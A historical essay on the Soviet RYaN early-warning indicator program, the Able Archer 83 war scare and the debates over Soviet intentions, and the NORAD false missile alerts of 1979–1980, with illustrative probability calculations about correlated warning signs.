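The catalogue also made some suspicions hard to disprove. The KGB noted that museums might close "under the pretext of repair work" and that troops might stay in their garrisons under the pretext of an exercise. An officer could therefore report a museum's closure even after learning that it really was repairing its roof.

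By 1986 the list had 292 indicators. In the Stasi's *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986), East German officers wrote that they could cover 226 of them, or 77%, "to varying degree". That percentage overstates their ability to detect an attack, because they admitted that they needed better access to the enemy's political and military leaders and had no reliable way to monitor the American strategic nuclear forces that would have carried it out.

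The same officers also proposed treating it as a possible sign of war if Western intelligence services reinforced their stations abroad, reduced the stations' activity, or kept to their usual routine when other events should have made them busier. A change in either direction can be informative if analysts know what is normal, and the Stasi set up a situation room partly to learn that. But if more, less and unchanged activity can all count as signs of war, analysts need to know how often each occurs in peacetime, and the report doesn't include those figures.

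### How reporting could increase the fear

Gordievsky described RYaN as a vicious circle. Headquarters asked residencies for alarming information, and officers had to supply it "even if they themselves were skeptical of it". The reports then alarmed headquarters, which demanded more. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board also described a self-reinforcing cycle.

The watch lists could feed Soviet fear even when officers were honest. If headquarters asks an officer in London about blood donation, he can truthfully report a new campaign for donors. He may know that hospitals run one every winter, but he has no reason to risk his career by arguing that the question is pointless. An analyst in Moscow then sees that the London officer has confirmed a sign of war preparations. If the officer would have sent the same report whether or not an attack was coming, it should not have changed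 anyone's estimate of the danger.

By 1984 the KGB had recognized part of this danger. According to Wolf's note, it gave its operational units tasks derived from the indicator list rather than the list itself, partly for secrecy and partly to avoid "boilerplate language". Reports went straight to the head of foreign intelligence as well as to the unit that supervised the residency, so he could see them before anyone had put them in context. Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer in Washington, wrote that RYaN information also went into daily briefing books for the Politburo.

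Gordievsky is the main witness for the circle, and historians do not have the residencies' reports from 1981 to 1983 to check his account against. But his account fits the instructions he smuggled out, and Wolf described the same obedience in East Berlin. In his memoirs, Wolf called the work "a burdensome waste of time" but said the orders were not open to discussion. He built a situation room with a direct link to Moscow and made his agents in West Germany available.

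### How ten signs can count as one

A long list of indicators has a statistical weakness even if every report is honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 and that officers observe ten signs, each twice as likely before an attack as at other times. If the signs are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely once it is settled whether an attack is coming, each doubles the odds. Together they multiply the odds by $2^{10}$, or 1,024:

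$$\text{odds of attack} = \frac{1}{9{,}999} \times 1{,}024 \approx 0.102$$

Odds of 0.102 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 9%. A government that saw a 9% chance of nuclear attack would have good reason to put its forces on alert.

Now suppose that one routine military exercise causes all ten signs. Soldiers lose their leave, headquarters work through the night, transport aircraft cross the Atlantic and radio traffic changes because the exercise plan requires it. An exercise might still be twice as likely before an attack, since an attacker could use it as cover, as the Soviet Union did before it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. But once officers know about the exercise, the ten signs add nothing:

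$$\text{odds of attack} = \frac{1}{9{,}999} \times 2 \approx 0.0002$$

The probability is now about 0.02%. An analyst who wrongly treated the signs as independent would overestimate the danger more than 450 times.

The KGB's catalogue made it easy to count one event as several warning signs. One urgent evening meeting of the National Security Council, the president's main security advisers, could match at least six entries: an extraordinary meeting, most of the members in Washington at once, a crowded White House car park, officials leaving dinners early, cancelled trips, and staff working late. Jones has also matched several military entries to NATO's exercise of November 1983. The compilers knew that exercises could mislead, and for a few signs they told officers to disregard activity that was part of a large staff exercise, but elsewhere they listed extensive exercises as a sign of attack.

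Leaving out the quiet signs causes a further error. Suppose that officers watch 226 independent signs, each present on 5% of ordinary days and on 10% of days before an attack. They should expect about 11 signs on an ordinary day and about 23 before an attack, so a day with ten is reassuring. Each absent sign slightly reduces the odds of attack, and the 216 absent ones together far outweigh the ten that are present:

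$$2^{10} \times \left(\frac{0.90}{0.95}\right)^{216} \approx \frac{1}{115}$$

The chance of attack falls from 1 in 10,000 to less than one in a million. But if the residencies reported only what looked alarming, headquarters would receive ten reports and nothing about the other 216 signs. It would then estimate the chance of attack at 9%, even though the day was slightly quieter than usual.

Fischer found no sign that the KGB or the Stasi had ranked RYaN's indicators or given them numerical weights, and he could not tell whether a particular number of them would have triggered a warning. In 1984 Shapkin had said that the list should include only signs indispensable to a surprise attack, but in 1986 the Stasi was still collecting as many indicators as possible. It had yet to identify the most reliable ones, which was a project for that year. Without weights, an analyst had to judge the danger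 from an overall impression of the list, and a longer list of positive reports could easily have looked more frightening.

### Doubts inside the system

Several senior people distrusted the project or the technology behind it. Vadim Zagladin, a senior official in the Communist Party's international department, noted that American computers had often mistaken flocks of geese or forest fires for Soviet attacks. According to Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Zagladin thought Moscow should be just as sceptical of a warning system built by Soviet scientists. Gordievsky himself later said that Soviet intelligence professionals had not taken RYaN seriously. If so, the vicious circle must have depended on people above them believing the reports.

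Shapkin's views are less clear. During his August 1984 visit to East Berlin, he raised "the problem of not getting deceived" by a large number of enemy measures and called "clear-headedness about the entire RYAN complex" a mandatory requirement. Jones concluded on Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, that Shapkin and Wolf were clearly worried that false warnings could lead to a Soviet pre-emptive strike.

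Wolf's note supports only part of that reading. The remark about deception concerns misleading signs, but the demand for clear-headedness comes in a passage about training staff, so Shapkin probably meant that staff had to understand the project thoroughly. The note does not connect a false warning with a pre-emptive strike. Jones and Miles also treat a comment about computer projects failing as East German scepticism, but in the note it is Shapkin's own advice, given after he saw the Stasi's computers.

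Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, thought RYaN was too narrow because it concentrated on a sudden nuclear strike and neglected other ways a war might begin, such as a crisis in central Europe. Adding them would have lengthened the list, which Shapkin's criticism would have shortened. The KGB agreed that these other scenarios mattered but put them off until later.

Most of these doubts date from 1984 or later, or come from memoirs. They show that some experienced officers recognised the project's faults, but not that anyone challenged the reports when fear was greatest.

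### Was RYaN working in 1983?

Historians disagree about whether RYaN was advanced enough in 1983 to frighten anyone. Miles, who used archives from across the former Warsaw Pact, argues that it was still a research and development project. Officials described it as a "multi-year, complex scientific investigation" into using computers for intelligence analysis. The KGB ran it from a research institute, and until early 1985 RYaN was regularly described in documents as a "problem" to solve, not an operation. The services did not settle on the 292 indicators until 1986. Miles concludes that no government would have trusted such an unfinished system when deciding whether to strike first.

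The American advisory board described a much more mature model, VRYAN, which it said the KGB had been running since 1979. The board also thought RYaN had been a major factor in the Soviet fear of attack.

The two accounts probably describe different things under one name. The Board used "VRYAN" for both the model and the collection effort, and Miles treats it as another name for RYaN. But a program that compares budgets, labour and weapons does not need a finished list of indicators, so the KGB could have been running the model while still arguing about whether to include blood drives on the list. The files Miles used also can't rule the model out, because the KGB gave it secret figures on the Soviet economy and may never have told its allies about it.

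There is little independent evidence for the model, however. Fischer's account of the KGB's computer forecast in early 1981 relies on a 1995 newspaper article. The Board's informants may have mistaken early research for a working system.

The collection of indicators is better documented. The Stasi's *About the Talks with Comrade V. A. Kryuchkov* (1983) records what Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East Germans about its progress in October 1983. He said that nobody had made the central decisions yet. His staff had filled seven binders with ideas, but the KGB had not decided where to put the centre that would assess the reports. This supports Miles, but Kryuchkov also said that some residencies, including the one in Bonn, the West German capital, already had assignments and were reporting every two weeks.

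In the autumn of 1983, officers were collecting signs for a system that did not yet have an agreed way to interpret them. Miles is right that this was no basis for launching a war, and his evidence is strong against the claim that RYaN persuaded Soviet leaders to put their nuclear forces on maximum alert. But it does not show that the reports were harmless, because an alarming telegram can frighten its reader without a finished computer system behind it, and the lack of an assessment centre would have made mistakes harder to catch.

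The KGB expanded the project after the worst of the war scare. In July 1984 it created a new division to coordinate the work, staffed around the clock by two people per shift. It set aside 300 posts for RYaN, 50 of them in that division. Jones suggests that false alerts in November 1983 may have prompted the change, but that reason does not appear in Wolf's note. The Stasi did not issue its own main order on the subject until February 1985. In a December 1986 letter quoted by Schaefer and colleagues, the chairman of the KGB was still thanking Mielke for help with "timely recognition of the danger of a sudden attack".

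### The reports that continued into 1989

Monthly KGB summaries survive from August 1986 onwards, and they are much calmer than Gordievsky's account suggests. The October 1986 report lists tighter policing in seven countries, including neutral Austria, and attributes it to the governments' response to terrorism. Police measures were on the list of signs, so the compilers recorded them even when they knew of an innocent explanation. In the May 1988 report, they described American and NATO activity as "essentially of ordinary character" and noted nothing especially worrying.

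Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, later dismissed the project as window dressing, saying it amounted to regular reports that a given country did not intend to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days. Such reports had some value because they recorded the absence of danger, which a residency reporting only alarming signs would have left out. But there is no evidence that anyone used years of reports of no danger to ask whether the search was still worthwhile.

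The last available summary covers April 1989, sixteen months after the United States agreed to destroy the Pershing II missiles that had made the telegram to London so urgent. The KGB did not close the project until late 1991, about a month before the Soviet Union collapsed.

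## Able Archer 83: what Moscow feared and what Washington concluded

Able Archer 83 was an exercise in which NATO practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It ran from 7 to 11 November 1983, and some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert at about the same time. Some historians take the alert as a sign that Soviet leaders feared a real attack under cover of the exercise, or even came close to striking first. Others believe Moscow knew it was an exercise. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984, with more confidence than their evidence allowed, that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war.

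### A tense autumn

Soviet commanders in 1983 still remembered the German attack of June 1941. Miles attributes that disaster more to Moscow's failure to act on the warnings it had than to a failure of intelligence. A commander who had learned this lesson would rather respond to a doubtful warning than ignore it.

The Pershing II missile threatened to leave such commanders very little time. By 1983, new radars and satellites gave Moscow about 30 minutes' warning of missiles from the United States and a little over 15 minutes' warning of missiles from submarines, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The Soviets calculated that the Pershing II would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes, less than they had before they built the new radars. The KGB's telegram to London had put the flight time at four to six minutes. In both cases, the Soviets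 assumed that the missile could reach Moscow. The Board put its range at 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned bases in West Germany, but Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500.

Eight minutes might not have been enough for anyone in Moscow to give an order. In an emergency, probably only the general secretary and the defence minister could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Andropov, the general secretary, had suffered kidney failure in late September and was too ill to attend the Bolshevik Revolution celebrations on 7 November, the day the exercise began.

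Relations with Washington were already very bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, killing all 269 people on board. The plane had strayed into prohibited airspace on its way from New York to Seoul. Kryuchkov of the KGB told the head of the Stasi that the Soviet side had been "absolutely convinced" it was on a reconnaissance mission. Western governments condemned the killing. According to press reports cited by the Board, Soviet officials concluded that the Reagan administration had engineered the incident to make sure the new missiles reached Europe.

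### What NATO rehearsed and how Soviet forces responded

Able Archer came at the end of a series of autumn exercises called Autumn Forge. In its scenario, Soviet troops had invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, and on 4 November they crossed into West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO responded with chemical weapons and then with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe. When these failed to stop the advance, it launched an all-out attack deep into Warsaw Pact territory. The participants were mostly headquarters staff, who exchanged messages about forces without actually moving them.

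NATO held the Able Archer exercise every year, and Soviet intelligence routinely monitored it, but the 1983 version was more realistic in some ways. Staff tested new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Their messages also moved the imaginary forces from normal readiness through several stages to general alert, whereas in earlier years the forces had been on general alert throughout. An eavesdropper would have heard something more like a real escalation to war. The White House kept President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to signal that it was only a rehearsal.

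The Board described the Soviet response as unparalleled in scale. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would deliver them. From 4 to 10 November the air forces suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The Soviets also flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archers, probably to find out whether American ships were moving forward. Some of the crews on alert had recently rehearsed, and a directive issued in October gave them 25 minutes to load one nuclear weapon onto an aircraft and 40 minutes to load two.

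### Why Perroots advised against a response

Leonard Perroots ran intelligence for American air forces in Europe. When he learned of the Soviet alert, his commander, General Billy Minter, asked him whether American forces should arm in response. Perroots advised watching the situation carefully. He later wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to justify increasing our real alert posture", in a letter quoted in Task & Purpose's *That Time an Airman Accidentally Prevented a Nuclear Apocalypse* (2021).

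The Board called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Nobody had told officers in Europe that Moscow might fear an attack, and they could see only part of the alert. American analysts learned of some of it weeks later. The suspension of flights did not look strange at the time because it overlapped with the holiday marking the Revolution.

More information could have led Perroots to favor either raising the American alert or leaving it alone. If he had known only that Soviet crews were preparing nuclear weapons, he might have thought that they were about to attack and that American forces should get ready too. If he had also known that the Soviets might fear an American attack, he would have had a good reason to leave the alert alone, because raising it could have seemed to confirm their fear. Soviet commanders might then have raised their readiness again, and each side would have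 had real evidence that the other was preparing for a war neither wanted.

Perroots came to worry about what might have happened if American forces had begun to arm as a precaution. He raised the question in a letter to senior intelligence officials in January 1989, shortly before he retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The letter prompted the Board's review.

### The case that Soviet leaders feared an attack

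The Board had "little doubt" that Able Archer genuinely worried the Soviets, though it found the depth of their concern hard to gauge. Its best argument was that Soviet commanders had ordered many of their preparations in secret. If they had wanted to intimidate NATO or frighten Western voters, they would have let the preparations be seen. The secrecy is good evidence against pure propaganda but weaker evidence of fear, since armies usually keep readiness measures secret.

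Soviet planning also made the exercise look suspicious, because the Warsaw Pact's own exercises always portrayed NATO as launching a surprise attack from a large training manoeuvre, before it had reached full readiness. The Board thought at least some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer such an attack. But it acknowledged that American intelligence had found no sign of the large-scale mobilisation that analysts expected before a war, and it suggested that the mixed response reflected real uncertainty in Moscow.

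Nate Jones, who fought for years to have the Board's review released, cites British documents in *War Scare*, an exchange of letters in which he and Barrass debated the episode (Jones and Barrass, 2017). The documents show that by March 1984 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had examined the danger, and that at least some British officers had seen "an unprecedented Soviet reaction". Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, told her ministers to consider how to remove the danger that Moscow would overreact after misjudging Western intentions, and she wanted advice on how to raise the matter with the Americans. People in London therefore took the danger seriously within months, but the documents record British judgements about what the Soviets were thinking.

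### The case that Moscow knew it was an exercise

Miles looked for evidence of the fear in files from the Soviet side and found none. East German officers knew much of the scenario in advance. They wrote that the rehearsal of nuclear war served the exercise's purposes and did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Czechoslovak officers gave Able Archer little more than a page in their report on the whole autumn series of exercises.

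According to Geli Batenin of the Soviet General Staff, Soviet officers also listened to an hourly test signal on NATO's communications for releasing nuclear weapons and believed they would recognise a real order. Kryuchkov confirmed this account. If it is accurate, Moscow had tactical evidence that could have corrected a mistaken strategic fear.

The Politburo's schedule provides some of the strongest evidence that Moscow did not come close to launching a pre-emptive strike. Its members held an emergency meeting the day after the Korean airliner went down, although Andropov was absent. They held none during Able Archer. Their first meeting after it, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters. On 24 November they discussed the economy, relations with West Germany, and a decision not to shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet doctrine required the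 Politburo's involvement in a pre-emptive strike, so it is very hard to believe that the country came close to launching one without its members meeting.

Miles traces the story of a near miss to Gordievsky, who said that on 8 or 9 November he saw an urgent telegram from Moscow reporting an alert at American bases. Gordievsky inferred that headquarters feared the countdown to war had begun. Nobody has found the telegram in the archives, and KGB officers who served in Washington do not remember one. Mark Kramer, a historian of the Soviet bloc, thinks that KGB agents reported rumours about the exercise and Gordievsky misread them. Vojtech Mastny, who has also worked with Warsaw Pact records, rejects the claim of a near miss too. Even Gordievsky later said that the exercise had shown growing paranoia but was "not a cause of urgent concern".

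This weakens the claim about what Moscow thought, but the evidence for the alert itself does not depend on Gordievsky's memory, because American and British agencies learned of it by intercepting Soviet communications. Miles accepts that some units took steps and that some missile bases raised their readiness, but he offers other explanations. Officers at the missile bases heard that the risk of attack was higher because of the national holiday, and large Western exercises had often led to Soviet counter-manoeuvres. He also says that the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise scenario reached the use of nuclear weapons, which would have been the worst time for a frightened government to relax. The Board's review puts the end of the alert as late as 11 November, and if that date is right, this part of his argument fails.

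Some of the later denials also deserve caution. Sergei Akhromeyev, deputy chief of the General Staff in 1983, said in 1991 that "war was not considered imminent" and accused Gordievsky of falsifying the story to improve his standing in the West. But the Board had a report that in the second half of 1984 Akhromeyev had called war "imminent" and compared the situation to the weeks before the German attack of 1941. He may have become more worried after Able Archer, the informant may have been wrong, or Akhromeyev may have later remembered the period as less tense than it was. Most Soviet officials who have discussed the exercise publicly did so years later, when few had any reason to admit they had panicked.

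### Barrass and the missing missiles

Gordon Barrass, who served on Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, takes a middle position. He accepts that many Soviet people were frightened, but does not think the men who would have decided on war expected an attack during Able Archer. Those men included Andropov, the defence minister Dmitri Ustinov, the General Staff and the heads of military intelligence.

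His main reason is the Pershing II. The Soviet General Staff expected a surprise attack to begin with these missiles, and the first ones became operational only in December 1983. An American president planning a first strike would have had little reason to attack a month before his best weapon arrived. Jones notes that American troops took missiles into the woods around three West German towns to practise release procedures. Barrass replies that these were older Pershing 1A missiles, which could not reach the Soviet Union, and that no account dates these movements to the exercise.

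Both sides have cited the same East German spy, Rainer Rupp, who worked at NATO headquarters in Brussels. Rupp reported that NATO was not preparing for war. In a 2015 interview he said that the Soviets had nevertheless been "completely convinced" that the exercise was cover for a real strike. The two statements are compatible, but the first is much better evidence because Rupp could observe NATO directly and knew about Moscow's mood only secondhand.

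### What the documents released in 2021 added

In February 2021 the US State Department's historians published Perroots's letter, which the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had refused to release. It gave more detail about the Soviet alert, during which the commander of the 4th Air Army had ordered "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons", according to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021). The same release showed that the CIA's reply to Perroots had admitted intelligence failures and accepted that the consequences could have been serious.

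According to the new papers, one squadron in each fighter-bomber regiment in East Germany also received orders to arm its aircraft with nuclear bombs and be ready to take off within 30 minutes. The War Zone's *Misinterpretation of 1983 NATO Exercise Led to the Soviets Arming 100 Jets* calculates that eight regiments would have provided about 96 aircraft, if the intelligence was accurate. Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) goes further, stating as fact that crews loaded real nuclear bombs onto several planes.

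An important clue was a technical complaint from a squadron based at Neuruppin in East Germany. According to a news report republished by the National Security Archive, the squadron asked to leave off the radar-jamming pod it was supposed to carry because of "an unexpected weight and balance problem". Crews might well have run into such a problem if they had hung live bombs on an aircraft for the first time, but a practice bomb or an unfamiliar fuel tank could also have caused it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2021) objects that such incomplete information cannot prove that live weapons were on the aircraft and ready for use.

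The release strengthens the case that the alert was large and had a nuclear element, but it does not show why commanders ordered the alert. Preparations to retaliate can look just like preparations to strike first. Historians may not get much more from American files soon. In 2024 a US appeals court upheld the CIA's refusal to release the letter under the Freedom of Information Act, and the State Department reissued its volume without the records. The National Security Archive has since put its own copies back online.

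### Three different fears

Much of the dispute comes from treating several claims as one. One of these, that Soviet leaders feared American superiority, has support from both sides. Miles, who rejects the view that the exercise nearly led to nuclear war, found that Warsaw Pact defence ministers spoke unusually frankly in late 1983 about the West pulling ahead. Soviet planners worried that accurate new American missiles could destroy most of their arsenal, and that Reagan's planned missile shield could stop the rest.

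The claim that the Soviets feared an imminent attack in November 1983 is much weaker. Some officers probably did, and the alert is consistent with commanders guarding against a danger they thought small but real. There is no good evidence that the Politburo shared the fear. Soviet leaders did worry about stumbling into war. Andropov told the former American ambassador Averell Harriman in June 1983 that war might come "through miscalculation" even if nobody wanted it. A leader with that worry has more reason to be careful with alarms than one who expects a deliberate attack.

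The claim that the Soviet Union nearly struck first has the least support. The Board did not make that claim. It wrote that the United States "may have inadvertently" put relations on a hair trigger, and that the situation could have become extremely dangerous if Moscow had misread the exercise. Fischer, a CIA historian, concluded that the war scare was real, but he also wrote that the superpowers were not in a crisis anywhere in the world that was likely to escalate to full-scale nuclear war.

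If Moscow was never deceived, Able Archer shows little about what would have happened if it had been. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, praises Miles's research but asks how volatile the situation was in 1983 and how likely the exercise was to set off a conflict. Moscow's calm response to a familiar event does not show that it would have stayed calm during a less familiar one. Torigian thinks the false satellite alarm of September 1983 may be the better test.

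He also notes that the belief in a war scare had consequences whether or not it was correct. It helped persuade Reagan to seek steadier relations with Moscow. On 18 November 1983 Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them.

### The American estimates of 1984

In May 1984, however, Reagan's intelligence agencies told him they "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". They gave this assessment of recent Soviet behaviour in a Special National Intelligence Estimate, a formal judgement on an urgent question. They considered the talk of war propaganda meant to discredit American policy and mobilise peace movements. In August they repeated the conclusion in almost identical words.

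The analysts had little basis for such confidence. In the same May estimate, they admitted that they lacked adequate information about the Soviet leaders' current thinking and had been unable to examine in detail how Moscow assessed recent NATO exercises. Deep in the text, they conceded that a genuine fear of attack was "conceivable". Readers who stopped at the key judgements would have missed these doubts.

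The analysts also inferred too much from missing information. Because only selected air units appeared to be on alert, they concluded that Moscow had "clearly revealed" that it did not expect an attack. The Board found that the analysts had apparently assumed a unit was at normal readiness whenever they had no information about it, and it doubted that American intelligence would have noticed an alert in such a unit. An officer who relies on a quiet warning screen makes a similar assumption.

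The analysts had heard other views. When Britain raised its concerns in the spring of 1984, a State Department intelligence officer prepared a sceptical briefing to "discourage the British", and some Americans suspected the British government of trying to make Reagan soften his rhetoric. In June the CIA director, William Casey, sent Reagan a memorandum from warning specialists who took the Soviet measures more seriously. Casey argued that military preparations that place a heavy burden on a country are more likely than speeches to reflect real concern. The Soviet Union, for example, had stopped lending army trucks for the harvest and had converted tractor plants to build tanks. Reagan reportedly found the events "really scary". His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, doubted that the Soviets could fear an American strike, since he thought they must know the idea was preposterous.

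The Board called this kind of projection mirror-imaging. McFarlane knew that the United States had no plan to attack without warning, but the Soviets could not know that.

### Comparative risk assessment

The Board thought the 1984 conclusions were wrong, but it objected even more to how analysts had reached them. The analysts had defended a single strong interpretation and explained away whatever did not fit. The Board wanted estimates on matters of national survival to use what it called comparative risk assessment, which meant setting out each serious explanation with a rough probability and the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it.

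It proposed three explanations for the Soviet behaviour. Moscow might have been spreading propaganda to stop the American military build-up. Rival factions in the Kremlin might have been exaggerating the foreign threat for their own purposes. Or Soviet leaders might really have believed that the United States was seeking superiority and might strike first. The table gives each explanation a probability and a loss, both invented.

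| Explanation | Chance that it is correct | Cost of wrongly rejecting it | Chance × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Power struggle in the Kremlin | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| Genuine fear of attack | 20% | 100 | 20 |

Propaganda is the most likely explanation and genuine fear the least likely, but the probability of genuine fear multiplied by the harm at stake is 25 times the total for the other two explanations. A president deciding what to guard against should therefore give most attention to genuine fear. At these levels of harm, that would remain true for any probability above about 1%.

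If Washington wrongly concluded that the Soviets were afraid, it might have toned down an exercise unnecessarily. If it dismissed real Soviet fear, American commanders might have held provocative exercises or moved forces in ways that set off Soviet warnings. The Board thought this second mistake could materially increase the risk of war.

A weakness of the method is that nobody can measure the harm it rates at 100. That harm depends on how terrible a nuclear war would be, which is hardly in dispute, and on how much a wrong estimate would raise the chance of one, which nobody knows. If the rating were only 2, genuine fear would score 0.4 and propaganda would come first. An official could also push any frightening theory to the top by giving it a high enough rating. The KGB's order "not to miss" an attack rested on similar reasoning, since a missed attack would have been far worse than a thousand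 pointless reports.

A large product therefore justifies looking for precautions with few downsides, but not acting as if the explanation were true. Suppose a Soviet planner puts the chance of an American attack at 20%. Being struck first would cause 100 units of harm, and striking first would reduce the harm from the war to 50. Pre-emption would prevent 50 units of harm if the attack is coming, but would start a war that causes 50 if it is not.

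$$0.2 \times 50 = 10 \qquad \text{against} \qquad 0.8 \times 50 = 40$$

The expected harm of striking first would be four times the expected good, and a first strike would make sense only if the chance of attack were above 50%. Sending more submarines to sea would do far less harm, even if the fear proved unfounded.

### Replies to the Board

Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the May 1984 estimate, stood by it, saying that the Soviets had been "just rattling their pots and pans". He also said that policymakers had already received the main conclusions, and that agencies prepared such estimates largely to recheck the data and bring out disagreements. If that was the purpose, the May estimate served it poorly, because the disagreement over whether the Soviets were genuinely afraid appeared deep in the text. The chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which oversaw the estimates, told the CIA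 director in 1989 that "the failing here was not grave".

Fischer answered the Board in a 2018 article, accusing it in the title of "scolding" the intelligence agencies. He had earlier argued that analysts underestimated how much aggressive American manoeuvres frightened Soviet leaders, so he agreed with part of the Board's criticism. But he did not think the exercise had nearly caused a nuclear war.

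Miles's evidence makes Ermarth's conclusion about Able Archer look better than it did to the Board in 1990. It does not justify how confidently he and his colleagues stated it, since they had none of the Warsaw Pact files that Miles later used. The Board also had a problem with evidence, because it tried to infer what Soviet leaders were thinking mainly from Western intelligence.

American analysts had also erred in the other direction, overestimating Soviet strength without the help of a computer model. In 1958 they thought that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on closing the "missile gap". By September 1961 they had used satellite photographs to cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the United States was well ahead. In 1976, after pressure from the President's Foreign Intelligence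 Advisory Board, the CIA invited a panel of outside critics known as Team B to reassess Soviet strength. The panel found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new way to detect submarines without using sound, but suggested that the navy might have deployed one undetected. It also expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 of its new Backfire bombers by 1984, more than twice the actual number. Such fears lasted into 1983, the year of Able Archer. According to The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* (2015), Australia's intelligence assessors told their government that year that the Soviet Union had achieved superiority in land-based missiles. A year later the KGB's model put overall Soviet power at 45% of American power.

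## The American false alerts of 1979 and 1980

In November 1979 and June 1980, computers at NORAD sent false warnings of Soviet missile attacks to other American command posts. In the first case, fighters took off, along with the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war. In the second, bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Officers recognized the errors within minutes, mainly because the satellites and radars had detected no missiles.

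American warning equipment had produced false alarms from the start. In October 1960 a new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, but officers quickly recognised the report as false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Zbigniew Brzezinski (1978), the national security adviser, told President Carter in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, and that NORAD's commander had expressed no confidence in any of them. This low number depends on what counts as an alarm.

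### Three kinds of conference

Warnings went to four command posts: NORAD in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and a backup centre in Maryland. When a sensor detected something, officers at the four posts discussed it in a conference call. Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated the June alerts for the Armed Services Committee, describe three levels of conference in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

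| Conference | Who took part | Purpose | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four posts | Decide whether a detection might threaten North America | 3,703 routine, 147 for possible threats |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Judge the threat and take first steps to protect the forces | 4 |
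| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | Bring the president into the decision | 0 |

The figure of 3,703 correctly totals the routine conferences held in 1979 (1,544) and the first half of 1980 (2,159), but it is not a count of false attack warnings. Officers held these conferences because a sensor had picked up a physical event that was not a threatening launch, or because somebody had moved or adjusted a sensor. They held about seven routine conferences a day on average, and nearly two others a week for possible threats. Routine conferences were almost three times as frequent in the first half of 1980 as in 1979, and Hart and Goldwater do not explain why.

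The figure also leaves out errors by computers and communications equipment, which caused the best-known alarms. NORAD spokesmen thought such errors happened two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of them before June 1980.

NORAD's opinion largely determined whether a warning reached the president. Under a 1977 notification table that the National Security Archive has published, a threat assessment conference immediately became a missile attack conference if NORAD expressed medium or high confidence in the threat. By October 1980, no missile attack conference had taken place.

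Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the Oregon coast registered a spent rocket falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, joined the call at 4 a.m. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom wrote that the radar had reported the launch "with high confidence". He found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

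Real missiles prompted the threat assessment conference of 15 March 1980. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that Soviet forces had fired four from near the Kuril Islands as part of their training, and that the area one of them might hit included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The other two conferences came from the false alerts of November 1979 and June 1980.

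### Test data on the live screens

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD headquarters showed a mass Soviet attack, and the same warning went automatically to the other command posts. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, explained the incident to President Carter in a memorandum attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). A test scenario had entered the live warning display, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false.

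Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data crossed into the regular display. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, James Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce "the precise mode of failure". He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

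Better training might stop people from loading the wrong tape, but it would not separate the tests from the live system. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the incident but had not received one for lack of funds.

Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed details that did not fit a real attack. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have tracked them were working normally and had detected none. The satellites were also working and had detected no launches. NORAD was in contact with the radar sites, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

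Brown wrote that officers had conclusively judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment eight minutes after the test data appeared. By either account, finding the error took about as long as the seven minutes a president has to decide on a response in Blair's timetable.

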